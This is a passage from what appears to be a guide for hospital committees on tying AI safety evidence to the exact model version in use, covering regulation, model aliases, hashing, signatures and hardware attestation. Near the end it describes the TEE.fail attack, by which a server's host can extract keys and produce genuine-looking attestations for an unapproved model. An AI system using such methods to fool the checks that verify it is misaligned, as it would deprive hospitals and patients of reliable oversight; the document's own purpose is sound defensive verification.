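| Sepsis cases missed | 100 | 110 |
| False alerts | 950 | 1,140 |

The hypothetical hospital would have 10 more missed cases and 190 more false alerts a year from a change the FDA had already allowed. The plan also needs a fixed baseline. If the company compares each version only with the one before it, five successive updates could each pass the test and together lower sensitivity to 70%.

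Hospitals learn about these changes mainly through the product's labelling. The FDA recommends that companies state in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan. It also recommends that they revise the labelling after each update to describe what changed, how the new version performed and how users will hear about updates, for instance through a version history. Congress allowed the FDA to require a notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan. Neither the law nor the guidance gives hospitals a general right to refuse an authorised update or to test it first. A plan can allow different changes at different sites, so two hospitals with the same product could be running different models.

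Device regulation ties evidence to a software version, at least partly. The FDA's rules on device identifiers require downloadable software to include its version number in its identifier and to display the identifier at start-up or through a menu such as "About". A committee can compare that number with the one in the test report. If they match, the vendor's software is nominally the same, but the number does not show whether the hospital has changed an alert threshold or connected a laboratory feed differently.

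### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

The nondiscrimination rule that ONC cited applies to hospitals, not to software companies. It implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and covers healthcare organisations that receive federal funds, including nearly every US hospital. The health department published the current version in 2024, and the rule's specific duties on decision tools have applied since 1 May 2025.

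A hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of "patient care decision support tools". The term includes paper scoring charts as well as AI, whether or not the FDA counts a tool as a device. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of those characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. These duties cover, for example, a sepsis model that uses the patient's age.

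In explaining the rule, the health department said that what counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, whether the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools.

HTI-5 makes this duty harder to carry out. Under HTI-1, the model card had to state whether a model used race, ethnicity, language, sex or date of birth as an input, so a hospital could get much of its list of affected tools from the record system. Now it will have to ask each vendor. ONC cited two safeguards as its reason for removing the model card requirement, but the card was a source of information that hospitals need to comply with one of them.

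The nondiscrimination rule imposes an ongoing duty to identify tools, though it does not tie evidence to a version or set a minimum accuracy. If an update adds age to a model's inputs, the hospital's earlier assessment no longer describes the tool, so even under this rule a committee has reason to ask what has changed.

### England's two safety cases

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT to produce a safety case, and DCB0160 requires a separate one from the hospitals and other organisations that deploy it. Both standards cover ordinary record systems as well as AI, and they apply in addition to any medical device rules.

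Each organisation must keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and what controls reduce the risk. It must then explain in a clinical safety case report why the remaining risk is acceptable. A named clinical safety officer in each organisation oversees this work. The officer must be a registered clinician with training in clinical risk management.

The two reports cover different hazards. For a sepsis alert, the manufacturer might assess how likely the model is to miss patients whose temperature stays normal. The hospital would have to consider what happens if its laboratory sends lactate results in different units, or if the only nurse who receives the alerts is on a break. The hospital starts from the manufacturer's report but cannot simply adopt it, because the manufacturer does not know the hospital's wards. The US has no equivalent rule requiring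 a hospital to document why it considers a particular AI tool safe.

The standards come closer than the US record rules to tying evidence to a version. A manufacturer has to apply its risk process to changes in a deployed system, and issue a new safety case report when a change alters the clinical risk. A hospital also has to reassess risk when it modifies the system. The manufacturer decides whether an update alters the risk, which is a weakness because the existing report can stand if it concludes that a retrained model is no riskier than the old one. No regulator approves the manufacturer's or the hospital's report in advance, so the quality of each depends heavily on that organization's safety officer.

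The long-standing editions of both standards date from 2018, before hospitals had language models that a supplier could replace remotely. NHS England has been reviewing them, so a committee in England should confirm which edition a supplier followed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also provides for health and care information standards to bind IT suppliers directly. So far, much of the pressure on suppliers to comply has come from NHS buyers who insist on it.

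### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest documentation duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if it is a device that needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alert or a tool that suggests treatments would normally count as high-risk. A chart summariser might not if its vendor markets it only as a way to save time on paperwork.

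These duties do not apply yet. The original date for AI in medical devices was 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays it to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a revision of EU device law under which most high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices, with the details left to later device rules. European hospitals cannot count on receiving the documentation the Act requires soon, or in exactly its present form.

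As written, the EU AI Act ties evidence to a version more firmly than any of the US or English rules. The vendor's technical file must identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones. It must also include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The Act does not require cryptographic signatures, so a scanned signature may be enough.

Hospitals have no automatic right to see that file, which is for regulators and the outside assessors. They receive instructions for use, which must include the system's accuracy, its known risks and any changes the vendor planned in advance. Hospitals must follow these instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A hospital that controls the input data must also ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for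 the system's purpose.

An update requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if the vendor did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. Planned retraining therefore does not require a new assessment, much as under an FDA change control plan. An unplanned switch to a different underlying model would probably require one, because the accuracy results in the file would no longer apply to the product.

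The same test applies to changes that a hospital makes. Suppose the hospital were in the EU and its vendor had obtained an assessment of the sepsis alert for adults only. If the hospital switched the alert on in its children's ward, it would change the alert's intended purpose and, under the Act, take over the provider's legal duties, including those for the technical file and the signed test reports.

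## Identifying the exact model that was tested and the one that is running

Version numbers appear in the FDA's device identifiers and in the EU AI Act's technical file, but they cover only the parts that the vendor chose to number, and a hospital tool can have many others. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a tool that a large Dutch academic hospital offered to clinicians in 14 specialties in 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo categorized each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which included the message and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as allergies and current medicines. GPT-4 then drafted the reply.

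A committee that recorded this tool only as "GPT-4" would have left out one of its two models and all four of its prompts. If someone had later removed allergies from the chart data, that entry would still have been correct, even though the drafts about medicines could have become less safe.

### What can change under one name

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Retraining changes the weights, but a vendor can retrain a sepsis model without changing anything a nurse would see on the screen.

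Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each of a model's weights. Qwen3-235B, which Yuksel describes running on a hospital's own premises, has 235 billion weights. They take up about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 118 gigabytes at 4 bits. Lower precision makes a model much cheaper to run, but it rounds the weights, which can change some answers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that the hosting company Together AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while another host, Groq, offered the same model without stating its precision.

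The prompt can also change, and so can the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to keep these settings fixed. Nobody else can set up the model in the same way if the test report leaves out the prompt and these settings.

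Some generative tools also retrieve documents. The assistant in Yuksel's hospital uses internal and regional clinical documents, medical literature and the patient's data. If the hospital replaces its antibiotic guideline, the assistant may give different answers about antibiotics even though the software hasn't changed.

Filters check the text going into a model or coming out of it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default and that OpenAI's own service does not. In a hospital, a filter for violent content could conceivably block the summary of an emergency visit after an assault, and a tester who used OpenAI's own service would not see that failure.

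Routing means choosing which of several models handles a request. A chart summariser might send short charts to a small, cheap model and long ones to a larger model. If the vendor changes the cut-off length, some patients' charts will go to a different model than they would have the day before.

Predictive tools usually have no prompt, but they depend heavily on local settings. One is the alert threshold, which McKinney and colleagues want testers to set before the test begins. Another is the mapping between the hospital's data and the model's inputs, including the units for lactate, a blood test used in sepsis. Since 1 mmol/L equals about 9 mg/dL, a tool built for mmol/L that receives values in mg/dL would treat a normal result as dangerously high.

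The last part is the display. One hospital could interrupt the nurse with a pop-up while another, running the same model at the same threshold, adds a coloured number to the patient list. The model's sensitivity would be the same in both, but staff would probably notice the pop-up sooner.

### Snapshots and aliases

Hospital software that uses a remote model includes a model name in every request, and the provider's servers pass the request to whichever model that name currently stands for. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. If the provider reassigns an alias, the next request goes to a different model, even though the hospital's software still sends the same name and the screen still shows the same product.

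The Chinese developer DeepSeek keeps an unusually clear record of which model each name refers to. According to its *Change Log* (2026), the name deepseek-chat referred to ten models in turn between May 2024 and December 2025, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 to DeepSeek-V3.2. Three of them arrived within six weeks in August and September 2025. A hospital that began a six-month silent run of deepseek-chat on 1 July 2025 would have mixed the results of five models. In April 2026 DeepSeek switched the name to another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name in July.

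A version number in a model's name does not guarantee that the name refers to a fixed snapshot. In April 2026, the name deepseek-v4-flash referred to a preview model. At the end of July, it began referring to a retrained model of the same size and design. In September, DeepSeek retired that model and temporarily routed the name to its successor, V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek announced all of these changes, so they were not silent updates, which are undisclosed changes to a running system that affect its behaviour. But for a hospital that does not read its supplier's change log, the practical effect is much the same.

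Naming habits differ so much between providers that a committee cannot recognise an alias by its form:

- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. The very similar claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its names with that generation.
- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes gpt-5.6 as an alias that leads to gpt-5.6-sol. It also lists chat-latest, which OpenAI updates regularly and recommends for trying out improvements, not for finished products. On the page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's name and its only listed snapshot are both gpt-6-astra.
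- **Google.** The auto-updated alias of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version, according to Google.

The committee has to ask the vendor for the exact model name its software sends, then look up that name in the provider's documentation.

For a model on Microsoft's cloud, the committee also needs to know the upgrade policy. Microsoft offers three for standard deployments. The model can move to each new default version when it becomes available, move only when the current version expires, or never move automatically, in which case the tool stops working when Microsoft retires the version. Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default. If the clinical vendor holds the account, the notice goes to the vendor, and the hospital may not be told. The account holder can see the current version on the deployment's details page, so a vendor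 that holds the account should know it.

Developers often don't specify which version of a model they use. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 692 open-source projects that use language models and flagged 381 (55%) for calling a model without pinning its version. The scanner reads one file at a time, so it can wrongly flag a project that sets the version in another file, but about 87% of these warnings were correct in a manual check. Open-source projects are not clinical products, and vendors may be more careful, but the mistake is easy to make because the model's name also works without a version.

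#### What a snapshot leaves open

Even a true snapshot keeps only part of the system constant. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. These changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic considers them the most likely cause if a customer notices an unexpected difference under a previously stable name.

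OpenAI reported a similar change in March 2026, when it fixed a small bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images. The model kept its name, and OpenAI expected some image tasks to improve. If a hospital tool used GPT-5.4 to describe photographs of wounds, its test results would have been slightly out of date from that day, and the tool would probably have performed a little better than they showed.

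#### Loose names in medical studies

Committees will find the same problem in published research. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) criticises a review that pooled studies of language models in mental health under labels such as "GPT-4". That name covered several snapshots that behaved differently. In one comparison, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 snapshots. Studies that name only "ChatGPT" are worse, because nobody can tell which model they tested.

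TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, calls for the model's name, version and snapshot date. For older studies that don't give these details, Zhang suggests using the publication date to narrow down which model was tested. A study published in September 2023 cannot have tested a snapshot released that November.

### What model providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could connect a provider's published safety results to the system customers use. They covered nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run models for customers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

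One rater scored the nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety results and versions. Four separate questions applied to the hosts. The rater used only public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to the providers' APIs, the interfaces that customers' software uses to send requests. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the providers again. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

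| What the provider does | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Exposes versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 |
| Documents fixed snapshots | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently stands for | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

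Most of the providers had done substantial safety testing and published the results. The last row is zero because none of them linked those results to the running system. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers' software could call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not state which dated snapshot produced the results.

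Anthropic came closest to identifying both the model it tested and the one its customers run. It stated that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, which customers can call by name. The study gives it only partial credit because some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also cannot verify that the snapshot they call is the one Anthropic evaluated.

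None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running. A safety test run through the API may therefore not apply to the chatbot, even if both have the same product name. This matters to hospitals whose staff use a general chatbot alongside the official tools.

A hospital also can't assume that it is free to run its own comparison. Six of the nine providers either banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking. A hospital testing a tool for its own patients is hardly a competitor, but it would be wise to get permission in the contract.

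#### Differences between hosts

A model's retirement date can also depend on where a hospital gets it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until September, 143 days later. A vendor that moved its product from one host to the other might have had to change models as well.

Only Together AI disclosed numerical precision for each model. Replicate went furthest in identifying versions, labeling each with a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from its files, and keeping old versions available. A tester can put the hash in the report, and a hospital can later request the version with that hash. The hospital still depends on Replicate to run the files that match the hash, but the label it requests will not be reassigned to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably conclude that no technical limitation prevents other providers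 from offering such labels.

#### Limits of the study

The study measured public disclosure, so a zero means that an outsider could not find or verify something. The provider may still have excellent internal records. A contract may give a hospital or its vendor access to some of them, such as version histories and hashes, as well as advance notice of changes. The finding that no provider allowed public verification therefore gives a hospital reason to ask for more information and does not prove that the hospital cannot get it.

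Only one person rated the providers, and another rater might have given some different scores. The paper also gives the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing models as three in one place and four in another. The zeros are more reliable than the middle scores because the researchers tried to disprove them. The evidence dates from around May 2026, and providers can change their documentation at any time.

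The sample included no clinical vendors or suppliers of hospital record systems. A hospital using a tool built on one of these models would have to trace the vendor's prompts, filters and thresholds as well as the model, which is harder than the task in the study.

### Hashing a self-hosted model and identifying a remote one

A hospital that holds the model files can use a hash to check whether they are the ones that were tested. SHA-256, a common hash method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The tester runs it on the model files and puts the result in the report. The hospital's IT staff run it on the files their server loads and compare the two strings. If the strings match, the files are for all practical purposes identical, because a change to even one weight would produce a different string.

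A hospital cannot tell from a failed match how large the difference is. The hash will fail to match whether the hospital has the right model in a lower precision or a different model altogether. Testers can help by testing the exact file that hospitals will install, or by testing each format and publishing a hash for each. The hospital can also hash its prompts, guidelines and settings files, since matching weights alone do not identify the whole system.

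*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that scores on medical questions differed between the July and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5, which had the same model name. It recommends self-hosting an open model with a controlled system prompt as one way to reduce the risk of such changes. That is sound advice for hospitals with the staff and hardware to do it, but many have neither.

When a hospital uses a remote service, it has no model files to hash. It sends patient data and receives text or a risk score, perhaps with a version name. That name is the provider's own statement about which model it is running. If a clinical vendor sits between the hospital and the provider, the hospital may not even see that name.

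*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* lists what researchers should record when a vendor does not disclose the exact model, and the list is equally useful to a committee. It includes the vendor's version name, the dates of use and any changes the vendor has announced. It also recommends keeping transcripts or a frozen set of sample outputs.

Sample outputs are particularly useful for a tool that produces a risk score, because it should normally give the same score whenever it receives the same data. A hospital could send the records of 20 invented patients through a test connection each week and compare the scores to several decimal places. Any difference would mean that something had changed, but identical scores would not rule out a change. The method is less precise for generative tools, because their wording can vary between runs even when the model has not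 changed.

### A manifest for the hypothetical sepsis alert

A manifest lists the parts of a configuration, each with its version and, where possible, its hash. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, which proposes standards for AI dietary advice, gives a list that would suit most generative tools: provider, model version, dates of access, system instructions, complete prompts, sampling settings, retrieval sources, post-processing, and human edits. A predictive tool needs fewer entries for the model but more for the hospital's data and alert settings.

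Suppose that the hypothetical hospital's sepsis model runs on the vendor's servers. Every hour the hospital sends each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and receives a risk score, and its own record system decides whether to raise an alert. The vendor tested the tool on past patient records. The test report has its own manifest, so the committee can put the two side by side. All the values here are hypothetical:

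| Part | Manifest in the test report | Manifest at the hypothetical hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product version | 4.2 | 4.2 | Matching |
| Weights | Snapshot of 10 February 2026, with its hash | Alias "sepsis-current", no hash | Unknown |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit | Not stated by the vendor | Unknown |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | None | None | Matching |
| Routing | One model for all adults | One model for all adults, according to the vendor | Matching |
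| Score calculated | Every hour | Every hour | Matching |
| Alert filter | None | No repeat alert for 12 hours | Different |
| Alert threshold | 0.60 | 0.70 | Different |
| Lactate data | mmol/L | Main laboratory in mmol/L, emergency department analyser not checked | Unknown |
| Display | None, because the test used past records | Pop-up for the patient's nurse | Different |

The product versions match, but the vendor may have retrained the model since February without changing the product's version number. The alias would then send the hospital's data to the new model automatically. A reviewer who compared only the product versions would miss such a change.

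The threshold is the most serious of the known differences. Someone at the hypothetical hospital raised it from 0.60 to 0.70, perhaps because nurses complained about false alarms. The reported 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity apply only at 0.60, and at 0.70 the tool will miss more patients with sepsis. The committee can restore the threshold to 0.60 or ask the vendor for results at 0.70. If the vendor kept each patient's score from the test, it can calculate those results without repeating the test.

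The 12-hour filter could change the 80% figure if the testers counted only alerts within a few hours of the first signs of sepsis, because an early false alarm might suppress the later alert that would have counted. If they counted a patient as flagged after a single alert, hiding the repeats makes no difference. The committee needs the report's definition of a correct alert to know which method the testers used.

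The difference in display is unavoidable in a test on past records, and it does not invalidate the 80%, because that figure covers only the model's flags.

The hypothetical hospital's staff can resolve one of the unknowns themselves by running a sample on the emergency department's analyser and checking which number and unit reach the tool. For the weights and precision, the committee has to ask the vendor which snapshot "sepsis-current" refers to, when that last changed, and what hash and precision the file now in use has. The answers would still be the vendor's statements, but they would be specific enough to check later against the vendor's records.

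Until the committee has those answers, it should not assume that the unknown details probably match. Unless the weights are identified, it cannot tell whether the test results describe the model in use, even if the hospital returns the threshold to 0.60.

Each entry in the manifest also needs a date and the name of the person who checked it. The manifest may become wrong overnight if the vendor points the alias to a different model.

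## How safety evidence is signed and verified

Comparing manifests only helps if the test report is the one the tester wrote. A report usually reaches a hospital as an email attachment or a download, and several people may have handled the file by then. Changing "version 4.1" to "version 4.2" on its cover would take a minute. A cryptographic signature makes that change detectable, and hashes identify the particular files the report covers.

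### Hashes and public-key signatures

A hash, the short fingerprint that identifies a model file, can also identify a report. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to make two different files with the same hash.

A hash alone does not show who produced a file, because anyone who alters a report can compute a new hash and send it with the altered version. The chipmaker NVIDIA therefore gives customers two checks, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. NVIDIA's software automatically compares checksums, which are hashes used to catch faulty downloads. Customers can also verify a signature, which confirms that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has tampered with it.

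To sign a document, the issuer needs a pair of linked keys. The issuer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. A signature made with the private key passes a check with the public key, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one that does. If *m* is the document, H the hash function, *sk* the private key and *pk* the public key:

h = H(m)

σ = Sign(sk, h)

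Verify(pk, h, σ) = accept or reject

The issuer sends the document and the signature σ. The hospital recomputes the hash from the document it received and runs the verification operation. If even one digit of the document has changed, the hash will be different and the result will be "reject".

The hospital also needs to be sure whose public key it has. A forger could sign a fake report with a new key and send it with the matching public key. To guard against this, the hospital can rely on a certificate, in which an organisation it already trusts confirms that a key belongs to a particular laboratory or company. It can also obtain the key when it signs the contract, before any report arrives.

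### What the tester does

A tester who wants to tie a report to the tested model can follow four steps:

1. Hash the model files, the configuration, the test set and the finished report.
2. List the hashes in a short statement, along with readable details such as the product version and alert threshold.
3. Sign the statement.
4. Have an independent service timestamp it.

Written as a formula, the statement and its signature are:

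S = (H(model), H(configuration), H(test set), H(report), readable details)

σ = Sign(sk, H(S))

The readable details are necessary because hashes are too strict for some comparisons. Two settings files with the same threshold of 0.60 will have different hashes if one has an extra space. Staff can compare thresholds by eye, but they need hashes to compare millions of weights.

The hash of the test set lets the tester specify which patient records were used without releasing them. If a vendor reports that version 4.3 of a tool is better than 4.2, matching test-set hashes in the two statements would show that both versions were tested on the same records. Publishing the hash before the test also prevents the tester from dropping difficult cases afterwards without detection.

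A timestamping service adds the current time to the hash of the signed statement and signs the combination with its own key. The timestamp shows that the statement existed by that time, but not when the tests took place. If someone later steals the tester's private key, the hospital can use timestamps to distinguish statements the tester signed before the theft from any the thief signed afterwards.

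Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, sets out a similar method for recording individual events, with medical decision support as one of the intended uses. Each record is a fixed number of hashes under one signature, so the record of a short note is the same size as the record of a large scan. Kao proves that anyone who gets a false record past the check must either have found two inputs with the same hash or have forged a signature. The records can also form a chain, in which each link is a hash of the previous link and the next record:

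link(j) = H(link(j − 1), record(j))

Deleting or editing one record changes every later link in the chain. A hospital could use such a chain for its own log of model checks, so that adding a missing check after an incident would leave a trace. Kao's company has built a prototype.

### What the hospital checks

The hospital then works through the evidence in this order:

1. **The signature.** Staff run the verify operation on the statement. If it fails, they stop, because nothing in the statement is reliable.
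2. **The signer's identity.** The key must belong to the organisation that supposedly ran the tests. A valid signature from an unknown person is worthless.
3. **Revocation.** Staff check whether the key or the report has lost its validity since the signing.
4. **The hashes.** Staff compare the hashes in the statement with those in the hospital's own manifest.

Software can enforce the identity check. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models from Sigstore, a free signing service that many open-source projects use. To verify a model, the user has to enter the signer identity they expect and the login service that confirms it. A signature from anyone else then fails the check, even if it is mathematically valid.

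Revocation is easy to get wrong because it covers two problems. If a tester's private key leaks, the organisation that issued the certificate can add it to a public list of revoked certificates, which standard software can check. But a tester may also withdraw a report for a scientific reason, such as finding that a fifth of the test patients had the wrong diagnosis. The key is still valid, so the signature on the withdrawn report will still verify. Hospitals can find out only if the tester publishes a list of withdrawn reports and someone keeps checking it after the purchase.

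### Four strengths of evidence

Signed evidence ranges from a PDF that names a product to proof of which model is processing a patient's data at that moment. The table lists the four main kinds, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves | What the hospital must trust | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed PDF naming a product | Who issued the report, and that it is unaltered | The tester's account of what it tested, and the vendor's use of version names | The vendor changes the model and keeps the name |
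| Signed statement naming hashes | Which exact files the tester says it tested | The tester's account, plus the vendor's word if the model is remote | The hospital can't hash files on someone else's server |
| Attested test run | That a particular test program, model and test set produced the result | The hardware maker and whoever reviewed the test program | The vendor later runs a different model |
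| Attestation while in use | Which model is processing patients' data | The hardware maker and whoever approves the software | Settings outside the protected hardware, and physical attacks on it |

#### A signed PDF naming a product

*Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues, 2025) describes a web platform that produces an "AI Product Passport" for heart-failure tools. The platform exports the passport as a PDF that the issuer can sign digitally. The sample passport is for a model from Amsterdam UMC that predicts the risk of death within a year. It includes a product identifier, a version number (1.0) and the intended users. It also lists as a known fault that the model sometimes overestimates risk for low-risk patients when a measure of the heart's pumping function is missing.

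A committee would want all of that information, but the model details do not include a hash. If the developers retrained the model and still called it 1.0, the signature on the old passport would still be valid, and nobody could tell from the document that it was out of date.

#### A signed statement naming hashes

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing model files from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. An OMS signature file lists the hash of every file in a bundle, which can include weights, configuration files and datasets, and has one signature covering the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. The user can check the whole bundle with one command.

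OMS works with several kinds of key. A company can use its existing certificates, or its staff can sign through Sigstore, which links the signature to an account instead of a key that someone has to store for years. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log called Rekor. hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* describes the signature file as three layers. The innermost is a statement in in-toto, a format designed for recording how software was made. A signed envelope wraps the statement, and a Sigstore bundle wraps the envelope.

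A model signature contains no safety results by itself. A tester could add the report and test set to the bundle, so that one signature covers both the model and the evidence about it. The format also reserves a place for custom details, which could include an alert threshold, but the tools did not support custom details in June 2025. The foundation is working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, to add details such as training data, model version and compliance. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out the coalition's own plans for tamper-proof records about models.

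An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product, can supply many of the entries for a manifest. Unless someone signs it, it can be changed without detection, like any other editable file.

When a model runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital depends on the vendor to report the hash of the file in use. The vendor could sign the hash it reports, but Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that signed receipts from a model provider are flawed because they come from the party whose honesty is in doubt.

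#### An attested test run

Special hardware can reduce the need to take the vendor's word. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off area inside a computer, which the processor protects from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. It produces attestations in the following way:

1. The processor sets aside the protected area and encrypts its memory.
2. As software loads into the area, the processor hashes it. The result, called a measurement, identifies the code and its settings.
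3. The person checking the computer, for example someone in the hospital's IT department, sends it a random number.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. The checker confirms that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the approved software, and that the random number is the one they just sent.

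The random number prevents anyone from recording a good attestation and replaying it after changing the software. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes the last step's three checks for AI that helps public agencies score funding applications. Bicakci stresses that the checks show which model, settings and input the agency used, but not whether the score was fair or correct.

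*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this hardware to safety tests. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and test data. The auditor loads both into the protected area in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the model, so neither side sees the other's material. After the test, the computer issues an attestation that binds the hashes of the model, test program and data to the result. The attestation then goes into a public log. Because the hardware records which file was used, a hospital no longer has to trust the tester to have used the right one.

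Someone still has to read the test program, because a program that printed "80% sensitivity" without running the model would also receive a valid attestation. In this design, the auditor shows the test program only to the regulator, so a hospital would rely on the regulator having read it properly.

The prototype ran a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's cloud with 500 prompts for each of three tests. It was slow and expensive because the protected hardware had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models:

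| | Protected hardware | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The protected run cost about 48 times as much as an unprotected one. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer GPUs with built-in protection to reduce this to as little as 5 times.

Accuracy was lower partly because the researchers had to compress the model to 4-bit precision to fit it into the protected memory. Their design lets the hardware compress the model and attest that the compressed version came from the full one. But a hospital running the full model would still have results for the compressed version.

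The method should suit predictive tools better, because a sepsis model is usually much smaller than a language model and can run without a GPU. A vendor that won't release its weights and a hospital that won't release its records could also use the protected area for local validation, since neither would see the other's files.

#### Attestation while in use

The attestation from a test run does not cover later use, so the vendor also has to run the model in protected hardware during routine patient care. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the protected area loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the public log, and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. After a missed case of sepsis, investigators could use this record to establish which model had scored the patient.

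In Anthropic's published confidential-computing design, a keyserver, the computer that manages the encryption keys, determines which measurements count as approved. Anthropic is also exploring versions in which other organisations check the code and run their own keyservers. A hospital would probably prefer that arrangement, since a vendor that controls the approved list could add an untested model to it. Bicakci reports that Microsoft's confidential service publishes a policy, which outsiders can verify, listing the versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved.

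Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested whether attestation could expose a swapped model. The experiment combined two records. One was a signed log of what an AI system did and who had authorised it. The other was an attestation from a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements of the software a computer has loaded. Sokolov hashed the outcome in the log together with a fresh random number and included that hash in what the chip signed, so that nobody could move the attestation to a different outcome. A small checking program then judged four cases:

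| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Correct model measurement, fresh random number | Attested |
| Different model measurement, standing for a swapped model | Contested |
| Old attestation sent in reply to a new random number | Expired |
| Forged outcome presented with a genuine attestation | Rejected |

All four verdicts were correct, but Sokolov ran the experiment on a single workstation, with a software emulator in place of the security chip and no AI model. The "model measurement" was a hash of a label instead of a model file, and the log was synthetic. The checking program did not verify that the chip's key came from a real manufacturer. The "expired" verdict should also apply when a key has lapsed, but Sokolov tested it only with the replayed attestation. The experiment therefore shows that the steps work together and can distinguish these cases, but it provides no evidence about how well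 real hardware would resist an attacker or how the method would perform with a clinical model. Sokolov acknowledges these limits and names a study on real hardware as the next step.

In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the secure hardware that produces attestations. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as cheap, simple and effective against the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker needs physical access to the server, where a device placed between the processor and its memory captures data that reveals the secret keys. With those keys, the attacker can run AI software outside the protected area and still produce attestations that look genuine. Physical access is much easier for the company that owns the server than for an outsider, who would have to get into a guarded data centre.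 Attestation is therefore better at catching mistakes and remote tampering than at catching tampering by a determined host.

Even perfect attestation covers only what is inside the protected area. For a sepsis model on a vendor's servers, that would normally be the model and the software around it. Hospital staff would still have to check the alert threshold in their record system and the units of their lactate results, since both would be outside the protected area.

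### Zero-knowledge proofs

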